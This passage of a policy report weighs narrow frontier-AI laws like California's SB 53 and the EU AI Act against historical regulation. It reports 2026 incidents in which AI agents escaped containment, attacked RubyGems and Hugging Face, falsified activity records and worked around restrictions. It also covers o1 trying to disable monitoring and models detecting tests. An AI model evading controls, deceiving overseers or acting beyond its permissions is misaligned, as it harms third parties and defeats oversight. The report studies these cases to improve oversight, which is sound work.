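The cost of waiting is also hard to estimate. For the internet, the report puts it at "millions of dollars annually". Its next sentence gives consumer losses of 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither figure measures how much of the loss better security rules in the 1970s would have prevented, or how much those rules would have slowed the internet's growth.

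The tobacco case is relevant to whether weak laws help stronger ones, because a weak federal rule got in the way of stronger state action. Bullock feared the Great American AI Act would do the same.

### How much AI resembles the ozone problem

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the four cases. The table compares the conditions that helped it with those for biological weapons and AI.

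| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No, many laboratories can grow germs | Yes, for now |
| Measurable target | Yes, tons of each chemical | No, the ban depends on purpose | Partly |
| Available substitutes | Yes, within a few years | Yes, other weapons | For some uses |
| Visible violations | Yes, in the air | Rarely | Only the largest |

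A ton of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever produces it. Training compute can also be measured, but it tracks danger much less closely. Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to find developers who need closer attention.

How hard companies will fight a rule depends on whether there are substitutes for what it restricts. Consumers wanted cold food and didn't care which gas kept it cold. Similarly, most chatbot users lose nothing if it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen. Superintelligence is different because the feared danger comes from general ability, which is what companies are trying to build and sell. A less capable model is safer, but customers who want the ability won't regard it as a substitute.

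Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the level of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than it should have been. A year later, other researchers traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions then dropped. This kind of check needs instruments and people to run them. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. Air measurements can't reveal a stolen AI model or a secret internal project, though a huge data center is hard to hide.

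AI is therefore most like the ozone problem when a law targets a few large developers and a specific dangerous use. A ban on superintelligence would also apply to few producers at first, but they would have no good substitute for it, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from permitted work, as they do with biological weapons.

### The limits of arguing from history

People who pick historical cases already know how they ended, so a supporter of early regulation can accurately cite tobacco and an opponent can accurately cite furniture foam. Four cases can show that a certain kind of success or failure is possible, but not how common it is. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a law's breadth. The Montreal Protocol, for example, had inspectable factories, a trade ban and a fund as well as a short list of controlled chemicals.

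None of the four cases involved a technology that can act by itself. The Morris worm came closest, since it kept spreading after its author tried to stop it, and germs can also spread on their own. But neither can recognize an inspection and change its behavior. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being tested. They also describe a test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, in which the model tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time when it believed that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Regulators have long dealt with companies that cheat on tests, but in these four cases they never had to deal with a product that might cheat by itself.

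## What the laws in force have shown so far

The AI laws have only a short record. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act does not apply until January 2027. The European duties are part of a very broad law, but they cover much the same dangers as SB 53, so experience with them is relevant to narrow laws too.

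Both laws soon faced a test when AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of several outside organizations in the spring and summer of 2026. This happened mostly while the companies were testing or training the agents.

### California's first year

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks of some kind before SB 53 took effect, so the frameworks' existence is weak evidence that the law works. The law added a duty to follow them but sets no standard for their content. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks.

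A dispute in February 2026 showed how much compliance with SB 53 depends on the wording of a company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A company that wants to avoid such disputes can write a vaguer framework.

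There is no public count of the incidents that companies have reported to California. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year starting in January 2027.

### Europe's first requests

Enforcement in Europe has been more visible. On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

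A company that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers can be fined. If the answers are insufficient, the office can examine the model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

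OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the office documents about their agents' break-ins, but it found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

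By late November the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no fines. Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate anyone, so this doesn't show that the office is weak. But the office is small. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

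### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Office can investigate an incident only if it hears about it. The AI Act therefore requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The trouble with this duty, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains, is the definition. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank.)

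The act distinguishes an AI model, which is essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, which is a product built around a model. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for systems. They added the rules for models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and these rules use the old definition unchanged. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

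- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Read literally, the act would not require a report of the most serious known case. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, about 1,200 agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some falsified the records of what they had done. OpenAI did not find out until a week after the breach, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law. The only remaining ground for requiring a report is harm to property, but the act seems to use "property" to mean physical objects, and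 the agents damaged none.

The Commission tried to fix the problem with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. Neither document binds the courts, but LawAI finds the Commission's interpretation convincing because the duty is meant to inform regulators of dangers that only the companies can see.

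It is also unclear which models the duty covers. The act mainly applies to models that a company has put on the EU market, and most of the attack came from an internal model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, and OpenAI released Sol on July 9, while the incident was underway. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the act. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty might not have applied. Some of the lawyers in Constantin's article argue more broadly that the act's research exemption covers all testing. LawAI answers that the act requires developers to run such tests.

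In the end OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. The office couldn't yet fine anyone, so fear of a penalty can't fully explain the decision. The duty to report may still have helped by giving the company a clear place to send a report.

### RubyGems and the Australian portal

OpenAI did not report an earlier attack, which targeted RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download Ruby code. On May 12, 2026, the RubyGems security team announced a major attack and suspended new sign-ups. The team first counted hundreds of packages uploaded by the attackers. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number at about 2,000.

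Four months later, three independent researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). They also used tricks similar to those of other agents OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. Much of the activity seems to have been a roundabout way to collect public documents from British government websites. One agent labeled its own code a malicious crawler. Some packages also tried to steal API keys, which work like passwords for software, through a flaw that the registry fixed only in July. It is unclear whether they succeeded.

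According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report of the attack, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit security flaws. The company also filed no report after its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets its reporting duty narrowly.

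A third incident is even less clear. An Australian government health portal was breached in June 2026, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office. Australia is outside the EU, but a breach there could still reveal a danger in a model that Europeans use.

Willison points out that OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems either, and he sees two possible explanations. OpenAI may have known about the attack and kept quiet, in which case a clearer definition might have been enough to produce a report. Or it may have failed to find the attack in its own records. In that case a clearer definition would have changed nothing, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and the law would also need to require companies to look for such attacks.

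The European definition failed in part because legislators drafted it for a broad law and then reused it for a problem they hadn't had in mind. This favors writing a separate law for frontier models, but SB 53 is such a law and would probably have caught even less.

### What companies and officials did without these laws

Three other episodes in 2026 took place outside any AI statute. In one, the Commerce Department temporarily banned foreign users from Fable 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model. SB 53 could not have led to this, because it gives nobody the power to stop a release. A narrow law like the FRONTIER Act would mainly have changed the procedure, by giving Anthropic the right to a hearing and setting an expiry date for the order. The absence of an AI law didn't protect Anthropic from government intervention, and it left the company with fewer rules to appeal to.

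In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer rewards what works. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes two changes made since: frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

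No law required either pause. Regulators may have had some influence, since the AI Office had sent out its questions four weeks before the September pause. Public alarm that month and the company's own interest in keeping control of its models may also have contributed. If OpenAI writes the new precautions into its safety framework, SB 53 will require it to follow them and, if it later changes the framework significantly, to publish its reasons within 30 days. This voluntary promise could therefore become enforceable, at least until the company openly withdraws it.

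Anthropic's episode involved smaller harms. On October 9, 2026, the company disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

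### Which incidents the laws would have caught

The table compares the reporting duties in California and Europe. Most of its entries are judgments about unsettled law.

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU act? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Probably not, as no injury is known | Disputed |
| Australian health portal, June | Probably not | Disputed |
| Hugging Face, July | Only if the agents' deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably, on the Commission's reading |
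| Claude's false tip to the police, July | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI model's internet access, September | Probably not | Doubtful, since it was a research model |

SB 53 doesn't cover most of these incidents because they caused no known injury. Its exception for deception by a model might cover the falsified records in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI would have had to decide whether the behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. LawAI says no developer can judge that with confidence. OpenAI also hasn't publicly said whether its internal model exceeded the law's compute threshold.

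California's government seems to agree that the definition is too narrow. Executive Order N-9-26 tells state agencies to recommend a new one that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI wants companies to report certain events whether or not anyone is hurt, including the theft of unreleased weights and any cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Among its other proposals are these:

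- Developers would report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, however little compute went into training them.
- They would report near misses that they consider important to public safety.
- They would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.
- The Office of Emergency Services could demand records and testimony, and could warn other developers exposed to the same failure.

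LawAI notes that SB 53 reports can currently be very thin. A developer only has to date the incident, describe it briefly, explain why the law covers it and mention any internal use of the model. The law doesn't let the state order a technical investigation or pass the report to other developers, although the next company whose agents escape may well make the same mistake.

These proposals would make the law longer without changing which disasters it is meant to prevent. A narrow law can restrict very little and still require companies to report a wide range of small failures. It probably has to, because a company that loses control of a model may have several harmless incidents as warnings before one causes harm. California's legislators wrote the size of the catastrophe into the reporting rules, which limited the state's chances of learning about one in advance.

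### What compliance costs

Opponents of these laws often say they will slow American companies down. Scott Alexander made a rough estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model could help cause mass deaths. His calculation runs as follows:

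1. Two nonprofits that do similar testing, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate.
2. A large company pays higher salaries, so it might spend $25 million.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%.
4. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay matter more than the direct expense, and suggested a total ten times higher, or about 1% of training costs.

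He allows perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips whose location can be verified. He calculates that if the United States could train a model ten times larger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times larger with all these measures in place.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, disputes the method. He accepts 1–2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra cost, but he thinks a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. He argues that coordinating with evaluators slows each round of experiments, and that this limit on speed may cost far more than a fixed tax. Alexander replied that his tenfold increase already includes delay, so Krishnan was counting it twice.

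They are partly talking about different things. Suppose a review delays each of a company's four yearly releases by one week. The reviewers' salaries may be trivial, but the delays add up to four weeks a year, or nearly 8% of the time. The company loses some sales but hardly any research time if it can keep training its next model during those weeks, and much more if every experiment has to wait. SB 53 requires neither kind of wait, so Krishnan's objection is stronger against laws that require approval before training or release.

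Alexander's percentage also depends on the size of the company. The same $25 million would be 5% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and a quarter of the cost of a $100 million training run. This is a good reason to exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that the rules on high-risk uses, a different part of the law, would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%, not counting outside verification. That is a larger share than Alexander's estimate, which is consistent with his view that rules on the many users of AI burden the economy more than rules on a few developers. But both figures are forecasts rather than costs that companies recorded after the rules took effect.

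Safety failures also cause delays. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about 3% of a year. Time and money aren't directly comparable, but if better containment had prevented that one incident, the time saved could easily have justified the expense of the kind of testing Alexander describes.

A commenter on Krishnan's blog said that the leading companies already do almost everything on Alexander's list. If so, the laws place little burden on those companies but also change little about what they do. Most of the benefit would then come from getting companies that would otherwise do less to do more, and from making it harder for the leaders to stop.

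### Why compliance is weak evidence of safety

A company can obey SB 53 completely and still be dangerous, because the law holds it to precautions the company chose itself. In Europe, too, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. Uuk describes an open letter whose supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check these declarations, for example on how much compute a company used and how its models scored in tests.

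The number of reported incidents is also hard to interpret. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and so look worse, than one that hardly monitors them. SB 53 makes this problem worse for models that companies use internally. As LawAI points out, a developer can limit what the state learns from its confidential summaries by assessing the risks of internal use less thoroughly. If California's first annual totals show no incidents, the reason could be that the models behaved well, that companies didn't look for incidents, or that the law's definition excluded the ones that occurred.

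The time a company takes to notice a failure might be a better measure. OpenAI took a week to discover the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip, and outsiders identified the agents behind the RubyGems attack after four months. These delays would matter little for a spam message, but even a week would probably be too long if a model were copying its own weights to another computer.

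## Testing a law against disasters that have not happened

In January 2028, SB 53 will have been in force for two years. If no AI disaster has happened by then, supporters can say that the law worked and opponents can say that it was unnecessary. Those two years will be little evidence for either claim, because two years without a disaster would be likely in either case.

### Why quiet years show so little

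Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 5% or 1%, and nobody knows which. At the higher rate, the probability of two years without a catastrophe is 0.95², or about 0.90. At the lower rate, it is 0.99², or about 0.98. Two such years therefore favor the lower rate by only about 1.09 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should be about 52% confident in the lower one.

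Ruling out smaller yearly chances of a disaster takes a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below *p*, there must be enough years without a disaster that a yearly chance of *p* would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. This requires roughly 3/*p* years.

| Yearly chance (*p*) | Probability of two quiet years | Quiet years needed to show the chance is lower |
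|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | About 60 |
| 1% | 0.98 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | About 30,000 |

These figures also hold only if the rate stays constant. In AI it almost certainly won't, because companies replace their models every few months, so a 2026 without a disaster would be little evidence about the models of 2029.

A year with a disaster would be more informative than a year without one. Suppose a law may have cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. A disaster in any given year would be five times as likely if the chance were still 5% as if it had fallen to 1%. But it wouldn't show that the law was useless, because even at 1% a disaster would happen once every hundred years on average. If the disaster were extinction, nobody would be left to record it, so people could only ever count the years without one.

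Researchers often test a law by comparing places that have it with places that don't. This hardly works for AI safety laws. If California's SB 53 makes a model safer, people in Ohio benefit too, so there is no untreated group.

### A break-even calculation

Lawmakers can instead ask how much a law would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Suppose it costs $100 million a year, which is what four large companies would spend on Scott Alexander's estimate of $25 million each, and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The law breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance by

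$100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 10,000.

Even a law that lowered the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.99% would meet this standard, but nobody could confirm that from the record of disasters. At the usual 5% significance level and with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, that would take about 15 million years of records with the law and another 15 million without it.

The answer also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the law prevented only disasters at SB 53's $1 billion threshold, it would have to cut their yearly chance by ten percentage points to justify the same cost. If the disaster killed all eight billion people, and each life were valued at $10 million, a cut of 1 in 800 million would be enough. Most of the economic case for such a law therefore comes from disasters far above the statutory minimum, which are also the least understood.

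The calculation counts what companies spend on compliance but not the losses from delays or from useful products that nobody builds. It leaves out the possibility that a weak law could raise the risk by reassuring people or by taking the place of a stronger one. It also doesn't compare the law with other uses of the money. If spending $100 million a year on vaccines and disease monitoring would cut the chance of the same pandemic by 1 in 1,000, a law that only breaks even is a poor choice.

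Above all, the calculation can't show whether a law could realistically lower the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. No law could if the chance is already below that. Experiments can help, because researchers can measure some of the steps toward a disaster without waiting for one.

### Two trials in biology

One such step is AI helping beginners do laboratory work that they could misuse. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether it does. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly chose 77 to have the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff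 who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The trial centered on three tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping them.

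This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further on partial measures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models could have slightly hurt users' chances or helped them quite a bit, but a tenfold improvement is unlikely.

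The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But its participants were beginners working alone with general-purpose models, so it doesn't show what a more skilled group with specialized tools could do.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result with models of the same generation. Participants answered hard biology questions and did design work on a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain. But its range of 2.63 to 6.87 is well above 1, which would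 mean no effect.

The two results are compatible, since answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. But the difference matters for the wording of statutes. SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with biological weapons without saying which kind of test counts. Neither trial involved weapons, but a company might conclude that its model gives expert-level help if it relied on computer-based tests, and the opposite if it relied on a laboratory trial.

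An invented example shows how such a trial fits into the break-even calculation. Suppose 20 people a year try to start a pandemic, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance is then about 20 in 10,000. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 8 in 10,000, and a law that removed all of AI's help would be worth eight times its cost. With only two attackers a year, the same law would not quite break even. With 20 attackers, AI would add 32 in 10,000 at the top of the trial's range and nothing at the bottom. A better trial could narrow that range, but no trial can show how many attackers there are or how much of AI's help a law would remove. A law that mainly requires companies to publish documents would probably remove only part of it.

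The result is also already dated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the research groups SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that many participants had failed because the models gave them wrong advice on steps they could do at a computer. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find that models help novices more. Hong and colleagues themselves warned that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

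### The hardened network

Hacking tests give clearer results because researchers can repeat them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. No model had completed AISI's first such test, a small and weakly defended network, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. Zero Energy had much stronger defenses and, unlike earlier networks, no deliberately planted weaknesses.

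The models began with a connection to the network but no password for its main systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

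Twelve successes in twelve attempts give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78%. A few days of testing thus gave a more precise answer than centuries without a catastrophe could give about the risk of one, though to a much narrower question.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do with them. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. One important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

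Other limits may mean the results understate what the models can do. AISI notes that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what most organizations have to worry about now.

The experts' expectations were wrong in both fields, but in opposite directions. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group in the biology trial to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". A legislature that relies on expert forecasts can't correct for these errors by assuming that experts always exaggerate or that they are always complacent.

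### A fixed list in a fast-moving field

SB 53's list of harms has held up fairly well despite this speed. Its clause on unsupervised cyberattacks became law about seven months before any model completed even AISI's easier network. This is some evidence that lawmakers can identify the worst harms in advance.

The list is less convincing on attacks that people direct, since it leaves out expert-level help with cyber weapons. This omission looks much more serious now that a model can break into a hardened network for a median cost of $168, though it may have seemed minor when models were mediocre hackers.

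Other parts of a statute probably become outdated faster than its list of harms. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so models went from never beating Zero Energy to always beating it in about four months. California reviews SB 53's definitions yearly, and could easily miss a change like that while it still mattered. A law that named a particular test would fare worse. A requirement to report any model that beat Zero Energy would have worked once, and after that companies might have had to report every leading model.

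This suggests that legislators should name the harms in the statute and let an agency choose and replace the tests. The agency would need people who can build them quickly, though five months of work by AISI did not hold back the best models even briefly.

### Randomized requirements

Legislators can also design a law to produce evidence of how well it works. Frazier's opinion article *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* recommends three ways to do this, though it gives no examples of how well they have worked. The first is to build randomized trials into the law. Some AI companies would follow one set of safety steps and others another, and the legislature would later move everyone to whichever set worked better.

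With so few companies, chance is hard to rule out. Suppose six large developers take part, three in each group. There are 20 ways to assign them, so even if every company in the first group did better than every company in the second, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that happening by luck. That is the strongest result possible, and one careless company in the first group would be enough to prevent it.

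Randomizing within each company would be better. For example, a law could have inspectors plant harmless faults in a developer's internal systems, such as an agent that tries to reach a forbidden website. A random draw would determine which projects got an extra layer of monitoring, and the inspectors would record how long the company took to notice each fault. If the extra monitoring raised the share of faults noticed within a week from 50% to 70%, about 90 faults in each group would usually be enough to show it. Inspectors could plant those 180 faults in a year by placing 30 at each of six companies.

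The trial tests one requirement at a time, and only for failures that inspectors can safely imitate. A model that detected that the faults were planted might also behave differently in a real failure. Still, if the duties in a narrow law did not help companies notice planted failures, that would count against the claim that a small law can reduce the danger. To test whether the law is too narrow, one group of companies would need broader duties, for example covering ordinary product safety as well as catastrophes. If that group also noticed more of the dangerous failures, it would suggest that the narrow law had left out something useful for preventing catastrophes.

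### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Frazier wants one in AI laws because outdated rules tend to survive. Truck drivers, for example, must put warning triangles around a parked truck, which is a problem for driverless trucks. He also mentions a rule that made food companies label products containing sesame. Many responded by adding sesame to more foods, since that was easier than making sure there was none.

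Legislators could notice a side effect like the extra sesame within two years, but not a prevented pandemic. Debates about renewing a law against disasters will therefore be lopsided, because companies can show what they spent, while the benefit, if there is one, is a disaster that didn't happen. Under a two-year sunset, legislators would have to decide when experience had shifted the odds by only 1.09 to 1.

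A sunset date may also fail to prompt any real review. Congress kept extending the learning period for private spaceflight although it had produced little learning. A sunset clause would work better if the law specified in advance what evidence the legislature must have before voting on renewal. For SB 53, this could include how many incidents the state first learned about from a company's report, and whether safety frameworks became more specific or vaguer after the law took effect.

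These measures could show that the law isn't working. If officials learned nothing new from the reports and the companies behaved as they had before, legislators would have good reason to let the law expire or replace it with something stronger. The evidence couldn't show which to choose, because the law could be useless whether the danger is small or so large that it needs a stronger law.

### Sunrise clauses

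A sunrise clause delays enforcement until the government is ready. As Frazier describes it, this differs from an ordinary starting date because the law contains a checklist. Enforcement begins only when the agency has staff and money and has consulted the companies, and the companies understand what they have to do.

This would address the complaint that state enforcers have too few people and too little expertise, but it would also give opponents an easy way to block a law without repealing it. A governor who disliked the law could leave the agency's jobs unfilled, and the checklist would never be complete, even as the models kept improving. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only weeks before the EU's AI Office could begin enforcement.

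A legislature could reduce both problems by making companies report incidents from the first day and delaying only the fines. It could also set a final date on which enforcement starts, even if the agency isn't ready. And it could replace part of the checklist with a drill, in which someone sends the agency a realistic incident report and checks whether the staff understand it and warn the other developers. It is easier to verify that the agency has filled twenty jobs, but a drill is a better test of whether the agency works.

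Readiness matters especially to the case for a narrow law because one attraction of such a law is that a small office can run it. If an agency with enough money and time still couldn't handle a few incident reports from a few companies, that would count strongly against relying on a narrow law, and even more strongly against a comprehensive plan that gives governments far more to do.

### Triggers agreed in advance

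Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed another kind of test in response to Plan A. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his response at length. Buterin is very unsure whether AI will remain a fairly normal technology or become superintelligent by around 2030. In the first case he would side with Plan A's critics, and in the second he would be closer to its authors.

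He therefore suggests that the two sides agree now on a list of events that would show something extreme is happening. His tentative examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25%, and an event involving "slaughterbots", small autonomous weapons that hunt people. If enough of these happened within a set period, everyone would become much more open to slowing or pausing AI. Both sides could accept the deal, because critics of Plan A expect the events not to happen and its supporters expect that they will. The side that turned out to be right would then have a stronger claim to be heard.

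Statistically, this is a much better test than waiting for a quiet period to end, because it uses events on which the two sides make different predictions. Suppose one side puts the chance of a trigger within three years at 40% and the other puts it at 2%. If a trigger occurs, the evidence favors the first side by 20 to 1. If none occurs, the evidence favors the second by about 1.6 to 1, which is modest but well above 1.09 to 1.

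Buterin's own examples come too late, though. Unemployment in the United States last reached about 25% during the Great Depression, and a super-pandemic, which might also have a natural cause, is what a narrow law is meant to prevent. Earlier signs would be more useful, such as a laboratory trial in which beginners with AI finish the core tasks three times as often as those without it, or a model taking over a well-defended network without help, which has arguably just happened.

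Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes the idea in theory but doubts it would work. He asks who would make such an agreement and how anyone could expect others to honor it. He thinks AI developers and governments have already rushed past many events that people used to consider obvious red lines. Buterin concedes that his proposal is probably naive, but he thinks the same of every plan for superintelligence he has seen.

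The doubt is strongest if the agreement is only an unenforceable promise to be open-minded. A statute could go further by making a specific measure take effect automatically, such as a three-month halt to larger training runs once an independent body certifies that a trigger has occurred. Opponents could then no longer block the measure by delaying and would have to pass a new law to stop it. American unemployment insurance has a similar mechanism that extends benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a certain level.

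But Congress can always change its mind. In 2011 it passed a law that would cut spending automatically if a committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and Congress postponed the cuts, then let them begin, and later loosened the spending limits several times. That suggests Mowshowitz is partly right. An automatic trigger can force a legislature to act for a while, but it probably won't hold for long if most members regret agreeing to it. An AI pause might face even more pressure, since it would stop some of the country's richest companies from doing what they most want to do.

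If a model escaped its developer's control and caused a disaster while companies were fully obeying a narrow law, better enforcement of the same rules would be a weak response, and the case for a broader law would become much stronger. Mass unemployment would not show whether the law had reduced the risk of catastrophe, but it would count against leaving everything else for later.
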